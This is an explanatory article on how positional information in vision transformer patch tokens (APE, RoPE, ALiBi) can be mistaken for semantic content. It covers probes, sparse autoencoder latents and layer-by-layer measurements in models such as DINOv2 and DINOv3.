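# Positional components as a confound in interpreting vision transformer patch representations

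## What is a positional component, and why can it be mistaken for meaning?

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small square patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that update them together. Researchers examine these vectors to learn what the network represents, such as whether some direction in the vector space stands for fur or for sky. Each vector also carries information about where its patch sits in the image. The positional component is the part of the vector that stays the same at a given location, whatever the image. Because photographs tend to show certain things in certain places, this component correlates with what the patches show, and an analysis that ignores it can mistake information about position for meaning.

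### Patches, tokens and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a language-processing network, to images with as few changes as possible. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels splits into 14 rows and 14 columns of patches 16 pixels wide, or 196 patches in total. The network flattens each patch into its 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3) and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. The patch token is this vector, or its updated version at any later layer. An extra vector, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch, and the classifier takes its final state as input.

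The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, twelve in the "Base" size of the model. A block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their result to what is already there. If z holds the tokens that enter a block, and LN is a normalisation step, then

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

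and z″ enters the next block. This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early step adds to it, location included, remains in the sum until a later block cancels it.

Attention uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. After scaling, a softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of all the values. This computation doesn't use the patches' coordinates. If two patches swap contents, their updated vectors swap too, and those of all other tokens, including the class token, stay the same. Without some added signal, the network therefore treats the patches as an unordered collection.

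Such a bag is still quite informative. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one model with no positional signal and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a linear classifier that saw five examples per class. It reached 61.4% accuracy, against 64.2% for the model with ordinary position embeddings. A two-dimensional scheme and a relative one both came within about 0.2 points of the ordinary one. They suspect that any scheme is easy to learn from on a grid as small as 14 by 14. The choice of scheme hardly affected classification accuracy in their test, but it matters a good deal more for where the location signal ends up inside the network.

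### Three ways to supply position

The original method is the absolute positional embedding (APE), a learned vector for each grid location that the network adds to the patch token once, before the first block. These vectors start training with no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, the positional embeddings of nearby patches are similar, as are those of patches in the same row or column. The patch vector therefore contains location information when it enters the first block, and later blocks can keep that information, copy it elsewhere or discard it.

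Rotary positional embedding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column, without adding anything to the tokens. Rotating a query at column u by θu and a key at column v by θv makes their dot product depend on the columns only through θ(u − v), so the attention score reflects the offset between the patches and not their absolute positions. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in a Base model, where each attention head has 32 such planes, 16 rotated by row and 16 by column. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024) calls this the axial version and proposes a mixed one, in which row and column jointly set the angle with learned frequencies, so that it can also represent diagonal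 directions. Both versions leave the values unrotated, so position reaches the residual stream only through the attention weights, and it does so in every block.

The patch tokens of a RoPE model carry absolute location, even though attention has access only to offsets. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained a single small attention layer to output the coordinates of every cell of a 32 by 32 grid from an input of fixed random values. The layer learned the task with both absolute encodings and RoPE. Mannes and colleagues trace absolute location in full-sized RoPE models to the border of the image, plausibly because a patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, so the offsets available to it reveal where it is.

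In the same toy task the layer failed with no encoding at all, and it also failed with the third scheme, attention with linear biases (ALiBi). *Train Short, Test Long*, the 2021 work that introduced ALiBi for language models, uses no position embeddings anywhere in the network. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) instead subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ − s · distance(i, j)

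where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and the key and the slope s differs between heads, so that some heads concentrate on close neighbours and others look further. For images, Pawlowsky and colleagues take the straight-line distance between patches on the grid and wrap the grid around at its boundary, to avoid asymmetries between patches near the edge and patches in the middle. They also fix the slope at one value for all heads, for the same reason.

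### Instruments that read patch tokens

Most claims about what a patch token means rest on one of a few tools. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs each token as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary unit, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation that varies from patch to patch and is zero on most of them. Analysts typically name a latent by what the patches on which it is most active have in common. Latents often match recognisable categories. In DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained on images without labels, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counts 479 of 491,520 latents above a strict threshold for capturing a broad concept, compared with 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of the model's own 61,440 features.

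A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property, such as "this patch shows a dog", from a network's frozen activations. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded linearly from the activations. It does not show where the information came from or whether the network uses it, as Mannes and colleagues point out for location.

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each patch by its supposed contribution to an output and overlays the scores on the image. Attention rollout, an early method used by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, averages the attention weights over all heads in each layer, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers to estimate how much of each input patch has reached the class token.

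None of these tools shows by itself whether a patch token differs from the others because of what the patch depicts or because of where it is in the image.

### Splitting a patch token into place and content

To keep the two apart on paper, write f(x, p) for the patch token of image x at grid location p, in some fixed layer. Then

f(x, p) = m + a(p) + c(x, p)

Here m is the mean over all images and locations. The positional component a(p) is the mean over images at location p, minus m. The content residual c(x, p) is what remains. By these definitions, a(p) averages to zero over locations, and c(x, p) averages to zero over images at each location. The two are therefore orthogonal on average. At a fixed location a(p) is constant, so the mean over images of its dot product with c(x, p) equals its dot product with the mean of c(x, p), which is zero.

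The idea comes from work on language models. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, compare it to a two-way analysis of variance, which splits a measurement into the average effects of two factors and a remainder. Their version has four terms because they also subtract an average for each text. In GPT-2, an early language model, the positional vectors lay close to a space of about a dozen dimensions and formed a smooth curve within it. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the method to images in the three-term form above, with means taken over 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

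The name "content residual" is slightly misleading, because c(x, p) can still depend on position. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) splits a vision transformer's output into a semantic term, a term that depends only on position, and an interaction term that depends on both. A purely additive formula has no separate interaction term, so the interaction ends up in c(x, p). For example, if a network represented an eye differently near the centre of the image than near the edge, the averages in a(p) would barely reflect the difference, and most of it would remain in c(x, p).

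*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports that linear probes cannot recover a patch's location from the residual c(x, p) at better than chance, and presents this as validation. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtraction has given every location a mean of zero, and a linear classifier has no signal to use when the classes share a mean. The result is therefore close to guaranteed. A non-linear classifier could still recover location from the spread or shape of the residuals.

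Papers also disagree somewhat on vocabulary. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) models each patch embedding as a mixture of semantic sources and non-semantic noise, and counts position as noise. That description is reasonable for someone who wants to compare objects across images, but the network needs position, because without it attention could not distinguish one arrangement of patches from another.

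### How place passes for meaning

Objects in photographs tend to appear in particular parts of the frame. This tendency is the scene-layout correlation. *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) analyses 48,167 objects that four observers, including the author, labelled in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene. Sky, ceiling and carpet appeared in much the same part of the picture across photographs, while the positions of plants and buildings varied more. An object's position depended little on the kind of scene, so these tendencies belong largely to the objects themselves. The pattern is very strong in street photographs. *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* (2020) divides the images of an urban dataset into three horizontal bands and finds that road takes up on average 36.9% of the pixels in the whole image, 87.9% in the lower band and 0.006% in the upper one. The strength of the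 correlation varies with the dataset, and close-ups of textures or microscope images may have almost none.

A confounder is a variable that is related to two others and so makes them correlate. Here the confounder is a patch's location, which affects a unit's activation through the positional encoding and predicts what the patch shows because scenes have typical layouts. A unit that responds only to location will therefore correlate with semantic labels, even though it doesn't detect what they describe.

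Suppose a unit is active on every patch in the top rows of the grid and inactive everywhere else, regardless of what the patches show. An analyst collects the patches with the highest activation, finds that most come from outdoor photographs and most show sky, and names the unit "sky". The name seems to fit, because the unit's activation map on a landscape covers the sky and ends near the horizon, and its activation over a whole dataset agrees well with hand-drawn sky labels. A photograph of a kitchen would expose the error, because the unit would be active on the ceiling and the tops of the cupboards. A photograph of a lake reflecting clouds would also expose it, because the unit would be inactive on the reflection. The analyst could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a unit ignores content because it is most active in the top rows, when a unit that does respond to sky shows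 the same pattern averaged over many photographs.

The argument has an exact form. Let z(x, p) be the unit's activation and let y(x, p) be 1 where the patch shows sky and 0 elsewhere. Write z̄(p) for the mean activation at location p and ȳ(p) for the share of images with sky at p. By the law of total covariance,

Cov(z, y) = Cov over locations of [z̄(p), ȳ(p)] + mean over locations of Cov over images of [z(x, p), y(x, p)]

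The between-location part measures whether the unit is more active in locations where sky is common. The within-location part measures whether, at a given location, the unit is more active in images that have sky there. For the unit that only tracks the top rows, z(x, p) always equals z̄(p), so the within-location part is zero and the whole covariance comes from layout. If the unit is a plain linear readout of the patch token, this division matches the decomposition exactly, because a(p) alone determines the between-location part and c(x, p) alone determines the within-location part. An SAE latent applies a threshold that mixes a(p) and c(x, p) in its activation, but the covariance formula still holds. Most everyday evaluations report only the total covariance. A position-matched baseline, which compares patches at the same grid location in different images, isolates the within-location part.

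The effect appears even without an SAE or labels. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) compared patch tokens across unrelated images in DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and found that patches on the left of one image tend to match patches on the left of another regardless of what either shows. The false matches appear mostly where the second image has little content, such as a plain background. This fits the additive picture, in which a(p) dominates the similarity when c(x, p) is small. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a later segmentation method, treats these matches as an established property of DINOv3 and corrects for them before comparing patches.

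### What an average over photographs contains

The definition of a(p) is unambiguous, but what it measures depends on the images that go into the average. Take the three terms of Yang and colleagues, with s for the semantic term, g for the purely positional one and h for the interaction, and average over images at location p:

m + a(p) = g(p) + mean of s(x, p) + mean of h(x, p)

In photographs, the mean of s(x, p) varies with position, leaning toward sky and ceiling in the top rows and toward ground and floor at the bottom. The estimated a(p) therefore mixes the model's own positional signal with the average content found at p. Even a network with no positional encoding would have a non-zero a(p) on photographs, because its top and bottom patches show different things. This objection applies to the estimate in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, which uses 5,000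 ImageNet photographs. Subtracting such an estimate removes some real content along with the location signal, and using its size to measure the strength of the location signal will tend to overstate that strength.

Spatial structure in the tokens does not prove that there is a positional signal, because images can produce spatial order by themselves. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) measured whether patches closer together on the grid have more similar vectors, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when this always holds. An untrained network without any positional signal scored about 0.6, because neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike. This score measures order within single images, not in the averages a(p), but the same caution applies to the averages.

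Inputs without scene layout separate the two better. Given an all-zero input, DINOv2 produced much the same grid-like pattern that Yang and colleagues had seen in its output for real images, and a version trained without positional embeddings did not show the pattern. Cuttano and colleagues feed DINOv3 an image of random noise and use singular value decomposition to find the leading directions of the output. They take these as an estimate of the positional subspace, the few directions along which patch tokens vary with location. They do not subtract the mean first, so the directions may include part of m as well as a(p). Another drawback of using noise is that the network was not trained on anything like it. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that location was easier to read from noise than from photographs of textures in most of the self-supervised models they tested. They suggest that the bias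 is either stronger on unfamiliar input or less mixed with real content. For their main measurements they used microscope images of uniform material, so that real gradients such as skies and sunsets could not skew the result.

Patch shuffling randomly rearranges the patch contents across the grid after their initial projection into vectors, while each slot keeps its positional signal. Over many random permutations, every slot receives the same mixture of contents, so any remaining difference between the averages at two locations must come from the positional signal, alone or in interaction with content. Mannes used shuffling to classify trained models. Spatial order fell to almost nothing in models without positional encodings, while a substantial part survived in those with APE, RoPE or fixed sinusoidal encodings. However, a shuffled photograph contains no whole objects, and the later blocks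 of a vision transformer build their tokens largely from surrounding context. The a(p) that shuffling yields in those blocks may therefore differ from the positional signal in the same network when it processes intact images.

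## Which models and layers carry a strong location signal?

Patch tokens in the final layer carry a strong location signal in DINOv2, DINOv3 and other models trained without labels, but a faint one in most image classifiers. The positional encoding largely determines where in the network the signal first appears, while the training method seems to matter more for how much of it reaches the output.

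### Reading coordinates from uniform images

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested the output tokens of eleven models. For each image, they fitted a linear probe that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its token, with each coordinate scaled from 0 to 1 across the image. They fitted the probe on about 2.5% of the patches and scored it on the rest by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average coordinates scores 0, and anything worse than that guess scores below 0.

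The probe works within a single image, so it can use anything that changes steadily across that image. For this reason, the main test used 100 electron-microscope images of uniform materials, such as powders, fibres and nanowires. Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated the test on 100 photographs of everyday textures and 100 images of random noise.

A copy of DINOv2 fine-tuned to use ALiBi serves as a check for location cues in the images themselves. It scored −0.06 on the micrographs, which suggests that they contain almost no cues a probe could use. It scored 0.26 on the texture photographs, some of which contain real gradients of colour, contrast or depth.

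The table gives R² for nine of the models. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden patches. CLIP learns to match images with captions, which Pawlowsky and colleagues count as supervision. Segment Anything learns to outline objects.

| Model | Training | Encoding | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S+ | self-supervised | RoPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2-S | self-supervised | APE | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
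| MAE (ViT-B) | self-supervised | APE | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything | supervised | APE | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DINO-B | self-supervised | APE | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-B | supervised | APE | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP-B | supervised | APE | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02-B | supervised | RoPE | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Supervised ViT-B | supervised | APE | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

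A coordinate spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so an R² of 0.86 corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the image's width, and an R² of 0.97 to about 5%.

The scores follow the training method more closely than the encoding. RoPE models have both the highest score on micrographs and one of the lowest, and APE models range from 0.07 to 0.86. Segment Anything is the exception among the supervised models. It was first trained as a masked autoencoder and then on labelled object outlines, and Pawlowsky and colleagues cannot tell which stage accounts for its score. The second stage may have led the network to retain location information, because outlining an object requires a prediction for every patch, whereas classification and captioning concern the whole image.

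The low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones. The micrographs were 600 to 800 pixels wide, so with DINOv2's 14-pixel patches the probe trained on roughly 45 to 80 patches per image, far fewer than the 384 numbers in each DINOv2-S token. With so few examples, a probe will find location only if it stands out from other sources of variation. The supervised model's score of 0.07 means that location is not prominent in its output, but some location information may still be present.

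### Channels that act as ramps

Pawlowsky and colleagues also probed single channels, the individual numbers that make up a token. A few channels in DINOv2-S stood out sharply. Plotted over the grid, each forms a smooth ramp, either diagonal or outward from the centre, and the same channels do so on a satellite picture and on a micrograph of a nickel alloy. The masked autoencoder also has such channels, but the supervised classifiers do not. The ramps hold only part of the location signal, since setting the four most positional channels to zero lowers the score of DINOv2-S on micrographs only from 0.86 to 0.84.

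A probe fitted and tested on the same image could be using something peculiar to that image, such as uneven brightness. Pawlowsky and colleagues checked for this by applying probes fitted on one micrograph to other images without refitting. DINOv2-S scored 0.80 on held-out patches of the original micrograph, 0.59 on a different micrograph and 0.49 on a texture photograph.

The transfer scores are better evidence for a strictly positional component, because a(p) is by definition the same in every image. Scores drop on transfer, possibly because some of the location signal changes with content or because some of the first score came from real gradients in the image. A new image can also shift all the predictions by a constant, which lowers R² even when their order across the image is correct.

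### How the signal changes with depth

In APE models, later blocks tend to encode location less precisely. Mannes and colleagues trained probes at every block of four such models, using shuffled patches, to identify a patch's exact cell among 196. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on tokens entering each block, numbered 0 to 11. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Model | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
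|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| AugReg ViT-B | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO ViT-B | 96.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 68.8 |
| Sharpness-aware ViT-B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 |

AugReg is a classifier trained with heavy data augmentation and regularisation. The last row is also a classifier, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method also abbreviated SAM but unrelated to Segment Anything. Three of the four models learned from class labels, and their accuracies at the last block range from 8.1% to 91.3%. Supervision alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the location signal fades, so anyone working with a particular classifier needs to measure it.

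*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports that the exact cell can be decoded from DINOv2 almost perfectly in early layers, but with only about 20% accuracy in the deepest ones. A supervised ViT drops to a similar accuracy at an earlier layer. The 20% is compatible with DINOv2's high R² at the output because the model keeps a patch's approximate region even as it loses the exact cell. An error of 11% of the image's width is nearly two columns on a 16 by 16 grid, enough to miss the right cell most of the time. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that fewer of DINOv2's individual channels follow location in later layers, while R² from all channels together stays roughly constant.

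In a RoPE model, attention has to build the location signal. Mannes and colleagues tracked this on shuffled patches by measuring the rank correlation between how close two patches are on the grid and how similar their tokens are. In all four of their RoPE models, the correlation starts near zero and reaches 68–100% of its peak by block 4. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that individual channels in DINOv3 become steadily more positional with depth.

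Whether the signal keeps growing depends on the measure. In the Base-size DINOv3, the rank correlation peaks early, at 0.95 in block 4, and is 0.85 in block 11. But a rank correlation ignores how large the differences in similarity are, and Mannes, who introduced the measure, describes it as a coarse proxy for spatial organisation. Both results would make sense if DINOv3's tokens are arranged in grid order early and location then takes up a growing share of each token.

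Mannes and colleagues compared an APE model and a RoPE model with the same training recipe and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The APE model's rank correlation is 0.57 at the input, rises to 0.84 in the middle blocks and falls to 0.38 at the last block. The RoPE model's rises from 0.03 at the input to 0.46 at the last block. The correlations change very differently across the layers but end at fairly similar values. This supports the view that training influences the final layer more than the encoding does, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

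Depth profiles like these can guide the choice of layer. In *AutoRASOR*, Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026) built a system that operates an electron microscope and decides where to zoom in by comparing DINOv3 patch tokens. A location signal would make identical particles in different corners of the image look different to this system. The team mapped the cosine similarity of every patch to an edge patch and to the centre patch, averaged the maps over 45 micrographs, and found that the influence of location grew between layer 5 and the final layer, 12, so they now read tokens from layer 5.

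Their maps compare patches within the same image, so part of the growth may come from attention mixing the content of neighbouring patches. Choosing an earlier layer also probably gives weaker object-level features, since the patches have had less processing by then. It would be a poor rule for APE classifiers, whose early layers hold the most precise location signal.

### The shape of the positional component

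The arrangement of the vectors a(p) shows what kind of location information a layer holds. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) averages DINOv2's tokens at each location and layer over a million ImageNet images. In early layers, the averages spread over many dimensions, which makes individual locations easy to tell apart. By the final layers, they span roughly two dimensions.

Two dimensions can encode a row and a column coordinate, but neighbouring locations then have nearly the same vector, so small variations in content can make them hard to tell apart. The collapse to two dimensions therefore fits the probe results for DINOv2, in which the exact cell becomes hard to identify while the approximate coordinates remain easy to read.

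*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* examines the same averages with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. In DINOv2 the locations form a nearly flat sheet at every layer, and neighbouring patches in the image are also neighbours on the sheet. In a supervised ViT the sheet has shrunk towards a line by layer 5. If the averages lay exactly on a line, a linear readout could recover only one quantity, such as the row or some mixture of row and column. That may be one reason supervised classifiers do so poorly when a probe has to predict both coordinates.

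The plots show only the three leading directions, so they make the collapse look more complete than it is. In the supervised ViT that Mannes and colleagues tested, a probe still found the exact cell for 71.3% of patches at block 5, an accuracy that would be hard to reach if the positions lay along a single line. The averages come from photographs, so what remains of the supervised model's sheet could also partly reflect the difference between centred objects and their backgrounds.

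### How a relative encoding yields absolute location

DINOv3's score surprised Pawlowsky and colleagues because the model's designers had adjusted RoPE partly to keep location from leaking into the tokens. To try to explain the score, they ran a toy experiment in which they trained a single attention layer to turn random values into grid coordinates. The layer succeeded with one- and two-dimensional RoPE but failed without any encoding, so its success must come from the rotations and not from memorising which values belonged to which cell. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the slowest rotations, which change little from one patch to the next, can represent long-range position. But because they trained the layer directly on coordinates, the experiment shows only that a layer can recover location using RoPE, not whether this happens in a real vision model.

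Mannes and colleagues probed four trained RoPE models for patch position. At block 4, the probes identified the row or column of patches at the image border with 95–100% accuracy, compared with 14–56% at the centre and 7.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the border, and the probes still identified the positions of border patches more accurately at block 11.

A simplified case shows how the border can turn offsets into coordinates. Suppose an attention head gives most of its weight to the patch immediately to the left. A patch in the first column has no such neighbour, but its attention weights must still sum to one, so it receives a mixture from other patches, which marks its token. In the next block, a patch in the second column attends to the marked token and acquires a different mark, and so on inward. Real heads spread their attention more widely, but this simplified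 case accounts for why accuracy is weaker at the centre and why RoPE models need several blocks to build up spatial order. The ALiBi models of Pawlowsky and colleagues use a wrapped grid with no border, which is probably part of the reason they carry so little location information.

The class token provides a second reference point. RoPE doesn't rotate it, so the score between a patch's query and the class token's key depends on the patch's own row or column, not on an offset between two patches. DINOv3 has four more tokens that RoPE doesn't rotate, called registers. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention from patches to all these extra tokens, accuracy at the border was still 72–91%, so the border works as a reference point without them. In DINOv3, however, the rank correlation at block 4 dropped from 0.95 to 0.19 and had recovered only to 0.54 by block 11, when the other three models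 were back near their normal level.

### Why DINOv2 can look both strongly and weakly biased

Cuttano and colleagues describe the positional bias of DINOv2 as markedly weaker than that of DINOv3, but Pawlowsky and colleagues used a probe to predict location from DINOv2-S with an R² of 0.86. These results disagree largely because the two teams measured different things.

Cuttano and colleagues assessed positional bias using dot products between tokens from different photographs. They saw false matches between tokens at the same location in DINOv3, but these were mostly absent in DINOv2. Projecting out an estimated positional subspace raised accuracy at matching corresponding points between objects by 3.1 to 6.6 percentage points in DINOv3 and by 0.3 points in DINOv2.

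For tokens at locations p and q in two unrelated images, the content residuals average out, and the mean dot product is

(m + a(p)) · (m + a(q))

Expanding the dot product of two patch representations gives only one term that depends on both locations together, a(p) · a(q), so only this term can favour matches between equal locations. For any single pair of images, it is added to the products that involve c(x, p), which are large when the images are rich in content. A positional component that is small relative to the content residual therefore barely affects the ranking of matches.

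A probe can weight a few directions heavily and ignore the rest. Suppose a token has 384 channels of equal variance, where one varies linearly with one patch coordinate and the others depend only on content. The position channel supplies about 0.3% of the variance and has almost no effect on similarity, but a probe trained on enough patches could read that coordinate from it without error.

Mannes and colleagues created an extreme case of this gap by permuting the learned position vectors across the grid in several APE models. Each location still had its own fixed vector, and probes identified the exact cell almost every time. But the rank correlation fell to about 0.01 because neighbouring locations no longer had similar vectors.

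The two teams' results differ partly because they used different images. The patches in a micrograph of uniform material vary little in content, so location accounts for more of the difference between them, whereas Cuttano and colleagues compared photographs of distinct objects. Both teams agree that the bias is stronger in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, a part of DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between patches stable, and mention the change of positional encoding as another possible cause. DINOv2 is less risky than DINOv3 for matching objects across ordinary photographs by cosine similarity, but a classifier trained on the tokens of a few labelled patches in a uniform image can pick up location from either model.

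## How do position-selective latents appear in sparse autoencoders?

A position-selective latent is one whose activation depends mainly on a patch's grid location. Researchers have found such latents in SAEs trained on supervised classifiers, CLIP and DINOv2. In early layers they tend to activate on a narrow band of rows or columns, and in the output of DINOv2 a few of them activate on the left, right or bottom of every image. Position-selective latents make up a tiny share of the dictionary but are active far more often than typical latents. The usual ways of naming latents can mislabel them as visual concepts.

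### Why the training objective produces them

An SAE rebuilds a token t = f(x, p) from an offset and a weighted sum of directions:

t̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The vector b is a learned offset, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, usually with length one, and zᵢ is the latent's activation, which cannot be negative. A small encoder computes the activations from t. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE of this kind with 49,152 latents on CLIP. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on CLIP and DINOv2. Both teams minimise

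‖t − t̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token.

The objective has no term for meaning, so training selects whatever directions reduce the error most for a given amount of activity. In the decomposition t = m + a(p) + c(x, p), the offset b is the same for every token, so it can absorb the mean m but not the positional component a(p). If no latent represents a(p), and the errors on content average out at each location, the expected error is

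mean of ‖a(p)‖² + error on c(x, p)

The SAE incurs the first part on every image, whatever the image shows.

Suppose the part of a token still missing from the reconstruction has a component s along the direction d. Without a latent for d, this component adds s² to the loss. With a latent of activation z, it adds (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. The latent therefore reduces the loss by (s − λ/2)², as long as s is larger than λ/2. A latent aligned with a(p) provides this reduction at the same locations in every image, whereas a latent for dog noses provides it only on patches that show one.

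A weak signal that is present everywhere can reduce the squared error as much as a strong one that is rare. If one latent is active on half of all tokens and another on 0.5% of them, the rare latent's activation must be ten times as large for the two to reduce the error equally. A penalty on total activation then favors the rare latent, because the frequent one's total activation is ten times as large. In an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations on each token, a location latent takes a place that a content latent could have used. That place is an eighth of the total with k = 8 and less than 2% with k = 64, so a small k should leave room only for the strongest location signals.

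*Into the Rabbit Hull* applies principal component analysis to the DINOv2 tokens of single images and finds that location typically matches the third to fifth components. Within one image, content varies more than the location signal does. But the location signal recurs in every image, while the content changes.

Standard preprocessing doesn't change this. Stevens and colleagues subtract the mean activation vector and scale each token to unit length before training. The subtraction removes m but not a(p), because they use a single mean for all locations.

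### Narrow bands and broad regions

The number of latents an SAE needs to represent location depends on the shape of the location signal. In the early layers of DINOv2, where the vectors a(p) spread over many dimensions, using a separate latent for each band of rows reduces the error. In the final layers, where these vectors lie close to a plane, a few broad latents are enough. Because activations cannot be negative, one latent cannot represent both ends of a left–right axis, so the SAE needs two latents with roughly opposite directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports pairs of nearly opposite directions in its dictionary, including "left vs right".

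*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers the widest range of layers. It trains SAEs on the residual stream throughout a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, and labels about 6,600 latents by hand. Latents labelled "positional" pick out a fixed place in the image whatever the content, and they appear in all three models. In the supervised ViT, the early positional latents tend to be active on specific rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers have more diffuse patterns. Together they cover the whole grid. The paper attributes the diffuse patterns to attention, which mixes information between patches.

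*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes the broad form in most detail. Its SAE has 32,000 latents, of which about eight are active on each token, so an average latent is active on 0.025% of tokens. It was trained on the 261 tokens that DINOv2-B produces per image: 256 patches, the class token and four registers. Latents that activate more often generally do so more weakly. Three latents stand out from this pattern because they are active across the entire dataset, at relatively low strength. They encode whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

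The error calculation predicts latents like these three for a modest signal that every image shares. There is no matching latent for the top, possibly because a weak or inactive bottom latent already indicates that a patch is near the top. If a patch activates two of the three, position takes up a quarter of its eight active latents.

### Footprint entropy

To find localised latents systematically, *Into the Rabbit Hull* measures each latent's footprint, meaning how its activation is distributed over token positions across 1.4 million images. If w(p) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls at position p, the entropy of the footprint in bits is

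H = −Σ w(p) log₂ w(p)

A latent that activates equally at n positions and nowhere else has entropy H = log₂ n. On DINOv2's 16 by 16 grid, a latent that is equally active everywhere scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits. One that covers half the grid scores 7 bits, one that covers a single row scores 4, and one that covers a single patch scores 0. Halving the area lowers the score by one bit, so a latent that marks the same half of every image still scores close to the maximum.

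Most of the 32,000 latents have high entropy, but a distinct tail has low entropy. The tail includes latents that are active only in narrow regions, such as the left or bottom edge, and one that is active only on the class token. It also includes hundreds that are active only on registers and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. With four registers, a register-only latent has an entropy of at most 2 bits, which is lower than that of a latent for a single row. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't identify a position-selective latent. An analyst also needs to check which tokens the latent is active on, or compute the entropy over patches only.

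Low entropy also doesn't establish why a latent is position-selective. *Into the Rabbit Hull* offers three possible explanations for its region-specific latents: leftover positional encoding, biases in the training data (the scene-layout correlation), or local geometric features. If sky fills only the top half of the frame across a collection of images, a latent that responds only to sky could have the same 7 bits of entropy as a latent that responds only to the top half.

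A latent can also score low just because it is rarely active. One that was active on only 20 tokens in the whole dataset cannot score above log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even if it has nothing to do with location. At the average rate, a latent in this dictionary would be active about 90,000 times over 1.4 million images, so this affects only the rarest latents.

### A screen for rows and columns

Mannes and colleagues looked for the narrow form directly. They trained one SAE for each of four APE models, on the tokens entering block 2. Each SAE had 3,840 latents and kept the 64 largest activations per token. They then screened the latents in three steps:

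1. For each of the 196 grid locations, they shortlisted latents by their mean activation at that location minus their mean activation elsewhere.
2. They averaged each shortlisted latent's activation over images to get a 14 by 14 map, and divided the mean of its most active row by the mean of the whole map. This ratio is the row selectivity. Column selectivity is the same ratio for columns.
3. For each location, they kept the latent with the highest row selectivity and the one with the highest column selectivity.

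This procedure makes 392 choices per model but selects only 20 distinct latents in the supervised ViT, 18 in DINO, 20 in AugReg and 24 in the sharpness-aware model. In the supervised ViT, ten are row latents and ten are column latents. In each group, nine latents are each selected across a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and these bands tile the grid in order. The tenth is selected only in scattered cells.

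The position-selective latents are active on 14–31% of tokens, while the median latent is active on less than 0.5%. In a model with 20 of them, they make up about 0.5% of the dictionary but account for 4–10% of all nonzero activations.

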